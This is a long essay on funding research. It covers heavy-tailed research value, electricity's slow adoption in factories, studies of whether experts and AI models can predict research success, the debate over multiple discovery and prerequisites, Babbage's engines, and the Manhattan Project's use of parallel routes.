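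Long neglect is weak evidence that a paper will matter later. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature in 2015 that a paper without citations after ten years would probably never get any. The team also found no way to predict which neglected papers would later attract a burst of citations, or when.

### Why averages are a poor guide

These scores have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. About 99% of the papers score below 33, while the highest score is 11,600. Similarly, in AI Impacts' trends, large robust jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress on average.

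If the value of research is also heavy-tailed, the average is a poor guide to what a typical project is worth, and a small sample can give a badly wrong estimate of the average. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 projects are worth $1 million each and the last is worth $9 billion. The average is about $10 million, though no project is worth close to that. A funder who backs 100 of them at random has a 90% chance of missing the valuable one, and would then estimate the average at $1 million. If the 100 include it, the estimate would be about $91 million.

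This makes it hard to compare ways of funding research. One programme may look far better than another because of a single project, and a few more years of results could reverse their ranking.

### Why electricity took forty years to transform factories

Even a technology that everybody recognises as important can take decades to affect the economy. The economic historian Paul David made this point about electricity in *Computer and Dynamo*, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity.

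Thomas Edison opened electric power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, and factories began using electric motors soon afterwards. But by 1900 those motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Devine (1983) calculated that their share of capacity had reached about 78% by 1929, about 45 years after factories first used them.

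David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing productivity, measured as output for a given amount of labour and capital, rose late and then quickly. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few unusual industries cannot explain the acceleration.

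Factory owners had good reason to wait before switching to electric motors, because replacing a steam-powered plant that still worked was usually unprofitable. In these plants, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines. Many owners who did buy electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafts, which brought only part of the benefit.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Walls no longer had to hold heavy shafts, so builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. These changes usually required a new building, and firms built many in the 1920s. Electricity from large power stations had also become much cheaper.

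Electricity was only one cause of the gains. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that higher wages led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer, which suited the new factories. The delay is therefore clearer than electricity's share of the gains. A crash programme to build a better motor in 1890 would probably have done little to shorten the delay, because most factories would still have been designed for steam.

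### Can anyone tell in advance which research will succeed?

If a small part of research produces much of the value, funders would like to know which part. Several tests in 2025 and 2026 examined whether experts or AI models can identify that part. Nearly all the tests used AI research, where results come quickly, and their criteria for a correct answer differed.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists and a language model could predict published experimental results. Each question described two ideas for reaching the same goal, and the right answer was the one that had done better on most of the benchmarks (standard tests) in a paper. On 45 pairs of ideas, panels of five specialists were right 48.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained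 on 6,000 other pairs was right 64.4% of the time.

That is 29 correct answers against 22, so luck could explain much of the gap. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. The evidence that the model learned something is stronger, because it was right on 77% of all 1,585 pairs, while untrained models did no better than guessing.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, to determine which research ideas had done better. A small model they trained to predict this was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. But the ideas in the main test came from the same years as the training examples, so it was not purely a test of foresight.

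Other researchers judged papers by their citations. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), the right answer was whichever of two papers had received relatively more citations. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test based on how quickly papers gather citations. Somebody who picked out the Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen paper in the 1940s would have done badly on the second test, because that paper gathered citations slowly at first.

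Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked models to propose ideas based on the literature up to a given date. An idea counted as correct if an AI judge matched it to a later paper. Qwen2.5, a small open model, beat GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader and so easier to match, and the team could not tell how much this had helped. Predicting what researchers will study is also different from predicting which ideas will work.

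*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between AI safety proposals with the preferences of experienced researchers, because nobody had carried out the proposals. The best model agreed with those preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did little better than guessing. These results show how closely the models' choices matched the experts' preferences, but the experts could be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

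AI models did best when they could run experiments and learn from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Participants chose the experiments and a separate AI carried them out, so coding skill mattered less. The goal was to achieve the best score possible. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). On this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

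This is strong evidence that AI can choose useful experiments when feedback is quick. But Jaffe and Sherburn set the problems, and each attempt lasted at most five days. Funders of basic research also have to choose the problems, and may wait decades to learn whether they chose well.

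## Must a discovery wait until its prerequisites are in place?

A funder can choose an excellent problem too early, as with wireless communication in 1850. Many historians and sociologists have concluded from such cases that a breakthrough has to wait for certain other advances and comes fairly soon after the last of them.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. As an argument about funding, the idea looks like this:

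1. Every breakthrough has prerequisites, meaning knowledge, instruments, materials, data or skills without which nobody can make it.
2. Most prerequisites come from people working on other problems, so a programme aimed at the breakthrough can do little to hurry them.
3. Once all the prerequisites exist and enough people are working on the problem, somebody will soon make the breakthrough.
4. Therefore the date of a breakthrough depends mainly on when its last prerequisite arrives, and spending on the goal before then will barely change that date.

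People often say that a field has reached critical mass when enough prerequisites exist for a breakthrough to become likely. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

Breakthroughs have prerequisites by definition. The claim that somebody will soon make a breakthrough once its prerequisites are in place needs evidence, which researchers have spent a century collecting. A programme can produce a missing prerequisite itself in some cases but not others.

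### Lists of multiple discoveries

The usual evidence that discoveries are inevitable is multiple discovery, in which two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, so if Darwin had died young, biologists would still have had the theory by 1858.

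In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. They concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions exist, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. "Given the railroad and electric motors," they asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

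Some multiple discoveries are striking because the discoverers had so little contact. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence used in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in a Japanese book by Takakazu Seki in 1712 and a Swiss book by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) gives this and many other examples.

Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that only those made once need a special explanation. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives one of his reasons: Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished when he died, and other people later made them again.

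Merton's claim is hard to refute. If only one person made a discovery, he could reply that others would have made it but stopped when they heard the news. This does happen, but we can't tell how often from the discoveries alone.

In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out another weakness of the lists: they show that multiple discovery is possible, but not how common it is, because their compilers didn't try to count the discoveries with only one discoverer. Collections of failed forecasts have the same problem.

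It can also be unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. Several scientists are often said to have discovered the conservation of energy in the 1830s and 1840s. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought they had really found various pieces of the theory, which others soon put together.

### Could chance produce the multiples?

Even a reliable list of multiples would not prove that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose many researchers each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and none of them knows what the others are doing. If the discovery would be made μ times on average, then the chance of it being made exactly k times follows the Poisson distribution:

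P(k) = μ<sup>k</sup> e<sup>−μ</sup> ÷ k!

If 1,000 possible discoveries were made at random, an average of once each, about 368 would never be made, 368 would be made once, 184 twice and 80 three or more times. A sociologist could collect the 264 discoveries made more than once and conclude that discoveries are inevitable, although researchers had missed more than a third of the possible ones.

The psychologist Dean Simonton used this model in the late 1970s. He argued that the recorded numbers of doubles, triples and so on fitted a Poisson distribution well, so chance could explain them and there was no need to invoke the spirit of the age.

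If discoveries were nearly inevitable, so that researchers missed fewer than 1% of the possible ones, the average in the model would have to be about five. But then about 97% of the discoveries they did make would be multiples, provided nobody stopped work on hearing that somebody else had succeeded.

### A long tail

The simple Poisson model assumes that every discovery has the same average number of discoverers. If that average is one, only about one discovery in 100,000 should have eight or more. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found that this assumption does not fit four collections of multiples: 264 from Merton, 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 that they identified themselves from citations. All four had a long tail, with many more discoveries that had a large number of discoverers than the model allows.

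A likely reason is that a few discoveries have dozens of groups pursuing them, while most have one or none.

To find their own multiples, Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which is meant to identify papers that replace earlier work. It sorts later papers into three groups and compares their numbers:

D = (N<sub>i</sub> − N<sub>j</sub>) ÷ (N<sub>i</sub> + N<sub>j</sub> + N<sub>k</sub>)

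Here N<sub>i</sub> is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N<sub>j</sub> is the number that cite both, and N<sub>k</sub> is the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both, and 100 cite only its references, D is (80 − 20) ÷ 200, or 0.3. A score near 1 means people who cite the paper have stopped citing what came before it, and a negative score means they mostly cite it together with its references.

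The score depends heavily on a paper's most-cited reference, which typically receives about 40% of all citations to the paper's references. If that reference has 1,000 citations and the new paper has 100, the new paper can score no more than about 0.04. Li and colleagues therefore take a high score to mean that a paper has displaced its best-known predecessor. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.88, and its most-cited reference is Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken proposal that DNA has three strands.

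The team took 12,564 papers with scores above 0.2 and at least 100 citations, and treated those with the same most-cited reference as possible multiples. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both built on Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof and reached equivalent results by different routes in 1936.

But two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. Li and colleagues found that highly disruptive papers were in the same field as their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. The fields were as broad as molecular biology, though, so being in the same field is weak evidence that two papers answer the same question. Independence is also hard to establish from citations. Li and colleagues count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as an independent proposal of the double helix, but Watson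 and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray results to build their model.

The index itself has other problems:

- It handles simultaneous discoveries badly. If one team cites the other, one paper can score very high and the other very low, and sometimes both score low, according to University of Virginia's *A New Measure of Scientific Disruption*. Researchers there and at Binghamton University have developed a replacement. The papers on which the two measures disagreed most turned out to be famous simultaneous discoveries.
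- Many important papers score low. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, scores 0.03. Papers that won Nobel Prizes average 0.1, which is also below the cutoff that Li and colleagues used.
- Errors in the data can create breakthroughs. If a database is missing a paper's references, nobody appears to cite them, and the paper may score a perfect 1.
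- Scientists do not seem to agree with it. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, compared the scores with researchers' own views of which of their papers were groundbreaking, and found that the two did not correspond.

The last result may partly reflect what breakthroughs are usually like. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis of 335 articles behind the breakthroughs that the journal Science chooses each year. In 77% of them, the researchers answered a known question in a way that fitted existing theory. Only 11% challenged earlier work.

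The long tail does not depend on the index, because it also appears in the three collections that did not use the index. But Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. A long tail among multiples cannot establish this, because it does not indicate how many breakthroughs had only one discoverer.

### How often do people discover the same thing?

Clancy looked for studies that had sampled research more fully. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians and scientists. Of these, 63% had been "anticipated" at least once in their careers, meaning that somebody else had published their result first. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were half finished on average, the chance of being anticipated over a whole project was about 2.5%. This is consistent with the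 career figure, because somebody with a 2.5% chance on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being anticipated at least once.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Nearly all of these researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had worked on the same protein. This happened with 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. Li and colleagues found a long tail in the same database, so multiples can be rare overall but very common for a few targets.

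The rate among patents seems to be far lower. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to whoever had invented something first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants appeared to have the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these cases between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compared that number with about 6.3 million successful applications and got a rate of 0.02%. This may miss many cases, because companies can settle a dispute or abandon an application before the office reaches a decision.

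Under the simple Poisson model, if 3% of the discoveries made are multiples, each possible discovery is made only about 0.06 times on average, so researchers would miss about 94% of them. The real share missed must be lower if many people gave up after learning that somebody else had the answer, but these rates are far from the 97% that near-inevitability would require.

### If one person gives up, will somebody else succeed?

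For the timing of breakthroughs, it matters less whether two people reach a discovery in the same year than whether a second person would have reached it eventually. Clancy made a rough estimate. Suppose a researcher drops an idea, and each year there is a chance q that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody does so for 20 years is:

(1 − q)<sup>20</sup>

If q, the annual chance that someone else makes the discovery, is 2%, the chance of 20 years without a discovery is 67%. If q is 3%, it is 54%. So an ordinary idea that one researcher drops would probably stay undiscovered for at least two decades. These figures assume that a project takes one year, so the 2–3% chance of being anticipated on a project is also the annual chance. If a project takes two years, the chance of 20 years without a discovery rises to between 74% and 82%.

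The calculation uses a constant q, whereas according to the argument about prerequisites, q changes. If new tools and findings keep making an idea easier to reach, q will rise and the wait will be shorter. But q will fall if researchers lose interest in the subject.

Political conflicts provide some evidence, because they have separated groups of scientists who started with much the same knowledge. In the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted apart. In the Cold War, mathematicians in the Soviet Union and the United States developed different specialities. The American Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem, asking everyone in America who might know how to solve it. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

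Good mathematicians on one side of the world failed for years to solve that problem, although a solution was within reach. This counts against the claim that once a discovery's prerequisites exist, somebody will soon make it. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because most of what either side missed probably interested only specialists.

Important ideas may well be different, because more people pursue them. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein's structure was likely to attract, using only information available before anyone began work on it. More teams worked on the more promising proteins, and the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that two teams had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

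Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being found each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. The 10% is illustrative, but he seems right that the main discoveries of science are less likely to be missed than the details.

But this applies only when researchers can see in advance that an idea will be important. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Nuclear fission was such a discovery. Once physicists knew about it, they knew what to look for next, and two teams soon found the extra neutrons it releases.

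### How long is "soon"?

Mathematics is a good place to check how quickly discoveries follow their prerequisites, because a proof usually shows which earlier results it needed. Whitty describes several cases in which one "unlocking idea" led to independent discoveries. In 2013, Yitang Zhang and James Maynard separately made major advances on the gaps between prime numbers. Both built on a method that three other mathematicians had found in 2005, after the subject had been stuck for almost twenty years. Around 2003, three independent proofs of a theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops appeared, all depending on a classification from 1987.

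These cases support the idea that a missing piece can hold back a discovery and that several people may make the discovery once they have it. But the waits were about 8 and 16 years. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann sketched a way to prove the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Two mathematicians completed proofs in 1896, 37 years later. A crash programme that halved such a wait would have made a large difference.

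Another way to test the argument is to look for inventions that came much later than they could have. The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have appeared earlier. Most could not, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). The exceptions it discusses include randomised clinical trials, which needed little equipment. Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took "so long"?* mentions the bicycle and the cotton gin as other inventions whose lateness has puzzled people.

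Potter's result is good evidence that prerequisites often matter, but such judgments are biased. Someone who knows an invention's history also knows what came just before it, and may mistake a helpful advance for a necessary one.

### Why one missing piece can block so much

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model that helps to explain why many breakthroughs might become possible only late, and then in large numbers. In the model, every product needs a particular set of components, which can be objects, skills or routines. People have so far acquired n of the N kinds of component, and they can make a product only if they have all the components it needs.

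If the n components are a random selection, the chance of having all s components of a given product is about (n/N)<sup>s</sup>. Now suppose that people already have one of the product's components, such as a new material, and want to know how many more uses it will have as they acquire others. Only the remaining s − 1 components can be missing. When the total grows from n to n′, the number of products of size s that use the material therefore grows by a factor of about:

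(n′/n)<sup>s−1</sup>

Tripling the number of components triples the uses that need one other component and multiplies those that need four others by about 81. Complex products are therefore rare at first and then increase very quickly in number.

Fink and colleagues illustrate the effect of missing prerequisites with 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients. A cook with 127 of the ingredients, a third of the total, can make just 597 of the recipes, about 1%. The recipes the cook can't make are mostly the complicated ones.

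The most useful ingredients also change as more become available. In the small kitchen, cocoa appears in 89 of the possible recipes and cayenne pepper in 43. In the full kitchen, cayenne appears in 7,950 and cocoa in 4,801. Recipes with cayenne have about eleven ingredients on average, so cayenne is of little use until the cook has many other ingredients. Similarly, a scientific finding may seem useless because the findings it would be combined with do not exist yet. This may be why some sleeping beauties become important decades later.

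Fink and colleagues could also use the growth law to predict correctly, from the recipes in the small kitchen alone, that cayenne would overtake cocoa. However, the predicted totals of 3,569 for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa were both less than half the true numbers.

The kitchen is a much easier case than science because all the recipes already exist, so the model leaves out the work of discovering that a combination is useful. Researchers also look for the components they think they need, whereas the model adds them at random. The growth law follows from counting, so the recipes illustrate it but are not evidence that science works this way.

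### The adjacent possible

Writers on innovation use the term "adjacent possible" for everything people could make by going one step beyond what they have now. An electric railway was in the adjacent possible once railways and electric motors existed. In 1750, an inventor would have needed to invent both first.

A finished technology can become a component of others, which brings them within reach. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) gives the example of GPS. Somebody starting from basic parts would need at least 13 of them, but somebody who already had atomic clocks, satellites and receivers would need only those three. If each component has a 90% chance of being available, the chance of having all of them is about 25% for 13 components and about 73% for three.

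Some combinations are not worth turning into standard parts, because each new part gives inventors more combinations to search. Fink and Teimouri tested this on words, recipes and combinations of drugs. Of about 65 million combinations of up to five ingredients that appear together in recipes, only 9,839 made new recipes easier to reach when treated as a single ingredient. In all three areas, at least 96% of the helpful combinations were complete products rather than fragments. A research programme may therefore help later inventors more by finishing one working instrument than by leaving several partly developed.

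### A breakthrough with ten prerequisites

Suppose a breakthrough has ten prerequisites, and each is equally likely to exist, independently of the others. The table gives the rounded chances as people acquire a larger share of all components.

| Share of all components acquired | All ten exist | Exactly one is missing | Two or more are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| 80% | 11% | 27% | 62% |
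| 90% | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| 95% | 60% | 32% | 9% |

When only half of the components exist, the breakthrough is almost certainly impossible. Increasing that share from 50% to 80% raises the chance that every component is ready by only about 11 percentage points, while increasing it from 80% to 95% adds another 49. People watching the field might therefore see decades of steady work with no result, followed by a breakthrough that seems sudden.

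There is no sharp threshold, however, so "critical mass" is a slightly misleading name. At 90%, the most likely situation is that exactly one thing is missing. An expert who says the field is nearly ready and one who says the breakthrough is still impossible may therefore both be right.

Real prerequisites are also not independent. Better microscopes, for example, may lead to several of them at once. If each of ten prerequisites has an 80% chance of being in place, the chance of having all ten is 11% if they are independent, but 80% if they always arrive together. Most fields are probably somewhere in between.

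### What this means for spending

If a discovery lacks one prerequisite and people know what it is, a large programme can work on it directly. Suppose the prerequisite has a 5% chance of arriving each year without the programme and a 30% chance with it. The programme would then cut the average wait from 20 years to a little over three. This can work even if the prerequisite is hard to make, as long as somebody can describe it well enough to pay people to look for it.

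Helping is much harder when several pieces are missing and nobody knows what they are. Suppose a breakthrough needs three missing pieces, which would arrive after 5, 12 and 20 years without help. A programme that identifies only the first and produces it in one year does not bring the breakthrough forward, because the last piece still takes 20 years. Even cutting the slowest piece from 20 years to 2 saves only eight years, because the breakthrough must still wait for the 12-year piece.

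In this second situation, a funder may do better to support many kinds of research and wait. The work will produce some of the missing pieces and help people identify the others. This is a version of Bush's case for basic research, but it depends on how much is missing, not on curiosity being generally better than planning.

In some cases between these two, researchers do not know the missing piece but have a short list of candidates, as with the element that Szilard needed for his chain reaction. A programme can then pay to test every candidate at once. This costs more than testing the most likely one first, but it may save years.

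Money can also help when all the prerequisites are in place, as they were for penicillin in the 1930s. Merton's condition for a discovery included the attention of enough researchers, which a programme can provide by hiring them. Funders need not wait for prerequisites in such cases, although it can be hard to tell whether an unknown one is missing.

### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage's machines are a difficult case for the argument. In the 1820s he began building a difference engine, a machine of metal wheels that would calculate mathematical tables by repeated addition and print them without copying errors. The British government spent about £17,000 on it, an enormous sum at the time. In 1833 Babbage's toolmaker, Joseph Clement, stopped work after a dispute over money and working arrangements. The government formally abandoned the project in 1842.

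By then Babbage was designing the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that would have followed instructions on punched cards. He built only small parts of it. The first working general-purpose computers appeared in the 1940s, about a century later.

A common explanation for Babbage's failure used to be that Victorian workshops could not make the parts precisely enough, which, if true, would fit the argument well. The Science Museum in London tested this explanation by building Difference Engine No. 2, which Babbage had designed in the late 1840s. The museum's engineers measured Clement's surviving parts and worked to no greater precision, using materials close to those Babbage could have bought. In 1991 they got the calculating section, which has about 4,000 parts, to work.

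This is strong evidence that imprecise parts did not make the machine impossible, but it does not prove that Babbage could have afforded it. The museum used modern machine tools to make many copies of the same part, whereas Clement's workshop had to finish such parts largely by hand.

Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read about Babbage's work and built a simpler difference engine with his son Edvard. They had a full-sized one running in 1853, and the British government later ordered a copy to help calculate life insurance tables. So it was possible to build a working difference engine in the mid-nineteenth century. Babbage failed for other reasons, including the cost, his quarrel with Clement and his habit of moving on to better designs. The Swedish machines were not a commercial success either, which suggests that there was little demand for them.

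If prerequisites are only knowledge, instruments, materials, data and skills, the difference engine had all of them and still did not succeed soon. Someone could defend the argument by also counting cheap manufacturing, good management and eager customers. But if anything that delays an invention counts as a missing prerequisite, no case could disprove the argument, and a funder can't use it to decide when to spend.

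The case of the Analytical Engine is less clear. The engine would have been much larger and more complicated than the machine in the museum, and nobody has built a complete one. The designers who succeeded in the 1940s could use electrical relays or office-machine parts that companies already mass-produced. In terms of Fink and Teimouri's model, they could start from finished components, while Babbage had to design almost everything himself. Missing prerequisites may therefore explain some of the hundred-year delay.

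Few other people tried in the meantime. Percy Ludgate, an Irish clerk, published a design for a programmable machine in 1909 and said he had completed his first version before hearing of Babbage's. Like Babbage, he never built it. The two designs came about seventy years apart, as one would expect from Clancy's calculation for an idea whose importance few people could see.

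## What did the Manhattan Project speed up?

The American government spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and had a working atomic bomb less than three years after the army took over the work. A century earlier, the British government had spent £17,000 on Babbage's difference engine without getting a complete machine. People who propose crash programmes often cite the Manhattan Project's success, so it matters what the money sped up and by how much.

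### What physicists knew in 1942

The American government began cautiously. In October 1939 President Roosevelt received a letter from Albert Einstein, written with Leo Szilard's help, warning that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany seemed to be working on them. The government first funded the research in February 1940, with $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy.

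Over the next two years, researchers identified two materials that might explode in a chain reaction. One was uranium-235, an isotope (a form of an element with a particular number of neutrons) that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The other was plutonium, a new element that Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified in February 1941. A nuclear reactor could make plutonium from uranium-238, which is almost all the rest of natural uranium.

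When the army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, physicists knew the principle of a bomb and what to make it from, but nobody had yet produced a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group did so in Chicago on 2 December, at a power of half a watt. In August, Glenn Seaborg's team had only a microscopic sample of plutonium, and nobody knew whether plutonium released enough neutrons when it split. A single laboratory instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram of uranium-235.

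General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took command in September 1942, asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the material needed for one bomb. They said within a factor of ten, so if their estimate was 100 pounds, the true figure could be anything from 10 to 1,000. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes Groves comparing himself to a caterer who has to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests.

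### From approval to the first test

Roosevelt approved full-scale construction on 28 December 1942. To save time, the army skipped most pilot plants and began building factories while scientists were still working out the processes. The army produced uranium-235 at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The first Hanford plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945, and the laboratory tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later.

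The project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009). In its most expensive year it took 0.4% of the country's gross domestic product and 1% of federal spending. An early estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Vannevar Bush, whose wartime research office ran the work before the army did, later guessed $400 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At its peak the project employed about 125,000 people, nearly one in a thousand Americans.

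In *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error*, Reed checked wartime power records and found that Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of all the electricity generated in the United States. Gosling repeats an incorrect claim that the figure was one-seventh. The project accounted for about 0.6% of US spending on the war, based on figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

### Several routes at once

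The isotopes of uranium are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. The project's leaders considered four ways to do this, and a fifth route that avoided the problem:

- **Electromagnetic separation:** a magnet bends the paths of lighter atoms more than those of heavier ones.
- **Gaseous diffusion:** uranium gas passes through a long series of porous barriers, and lighter molecules get through slightly more easily.
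- **Centrifuges:** a spinning cylinder pushes heavier molecules outwards.
- **Thermal diffusion:** lighter molecules collect near the hot wall of a vertical pipe and rise to the top.
- **Plutonium:** a reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which is a different element, so chemists can extract it.

In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which route was best, so they recommended pursuing all of them except thermal diffusion, which an earlier committee had rejected. Bush's deputy, James Conant, warned him that if they dropped some routes they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves later took the same view, because he considered time more important than money. The leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942, after its parts kept failing, and built full-scale plants for the other three.

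Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. The simplest was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they exceeded the critical mass. A small group studied implosion as a backup. In that design, explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium would squeeze it until it was dense enough to explode.

By the summer of 1944 most of this was going badly. At the electromagnetic plant, magnet coils had shorted out and vacuum tanks had leaked. The first four production units did not run together until April, four months late. Nobody could make a good enough barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant, which needed a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch.

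The plutonium gun then failed altogether. Los Alamos had tested plutonium made in a particle accelerator, but in April 1944 it received the first samples from a reactor. In a reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which often splits by itself and releases neutrons. This spontaneous fission was five times as frequent in the reactor samples. The stray neutrons would start the chain reaction before the gun's two pieces of plutonium had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Seaborg had warned that this might happen. In July the leaders abandoned the plutonium gun.

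Lenfle observes that the project now had too little uranium for its bomb design, and no working design for the plutonium it would soon have. Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion, but he kept the staff and equipment for the gun available for another month in case the measurements were wrong. The hardest problem was to make the plutonium collapse evenly from every side, which nobody had done before. The team settled the design only around the end of February 1945.

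The project solved the uranium problem differently, by using its separation methods in sequence. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop thermal diffusion for the navy, and in the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it as a first step. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but it could supply the other plants with partly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. By the spring of 1945, uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, and finally electromagnetic separation.

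Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project was more flexible than the race economists had usually described, in which managers try parallel approaches and eventually pick a winner. Its leaders combined competing methods, moved people between them and added one they had earlier rejected. They could link the uranium plants because each took in uranium and produced slightly richer uranium, but they could not join two bomb designs in this way.

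### The arithmetic of parallel approaches

Suppose a project can succeed by any one of three routes, and each independently has a 40% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 78%

Each extra route adds less than the one before. Two routes give a 64% chance of success, three give 78%, four give 87% and five give 92%. According to Lenfle, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, similarly concluded in the 1950s that extra attempts quickly lose value beyond three or four.

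The chance that at least one route succeeds is lower if the routes share a weakness. For example, every route to the bomb would have been at risk of failing if the bomb had needed ten times more material than the scientists estimated. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a problem that stops all three routes, and that each route has a 50% chance of success if the problem doesn't occur. Each route still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.8 × (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>), or 70%.

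If three independent routes each have a 40% chance of success, funding all three at once costs three times as much as funding one and raises the chance of success from 40% to 78%. A funder who tried them one after another and stopped at the first success would have the same 78% chance, but would pay for only about two routes on average (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96). If each attempt took three years, however, the work could take nine. Parallel approaches mainly save time, so they make most sense when finishing sooner matters a great deal.

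Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives figures that show what the different routes cost.

| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion plant | $16 million | 1% |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
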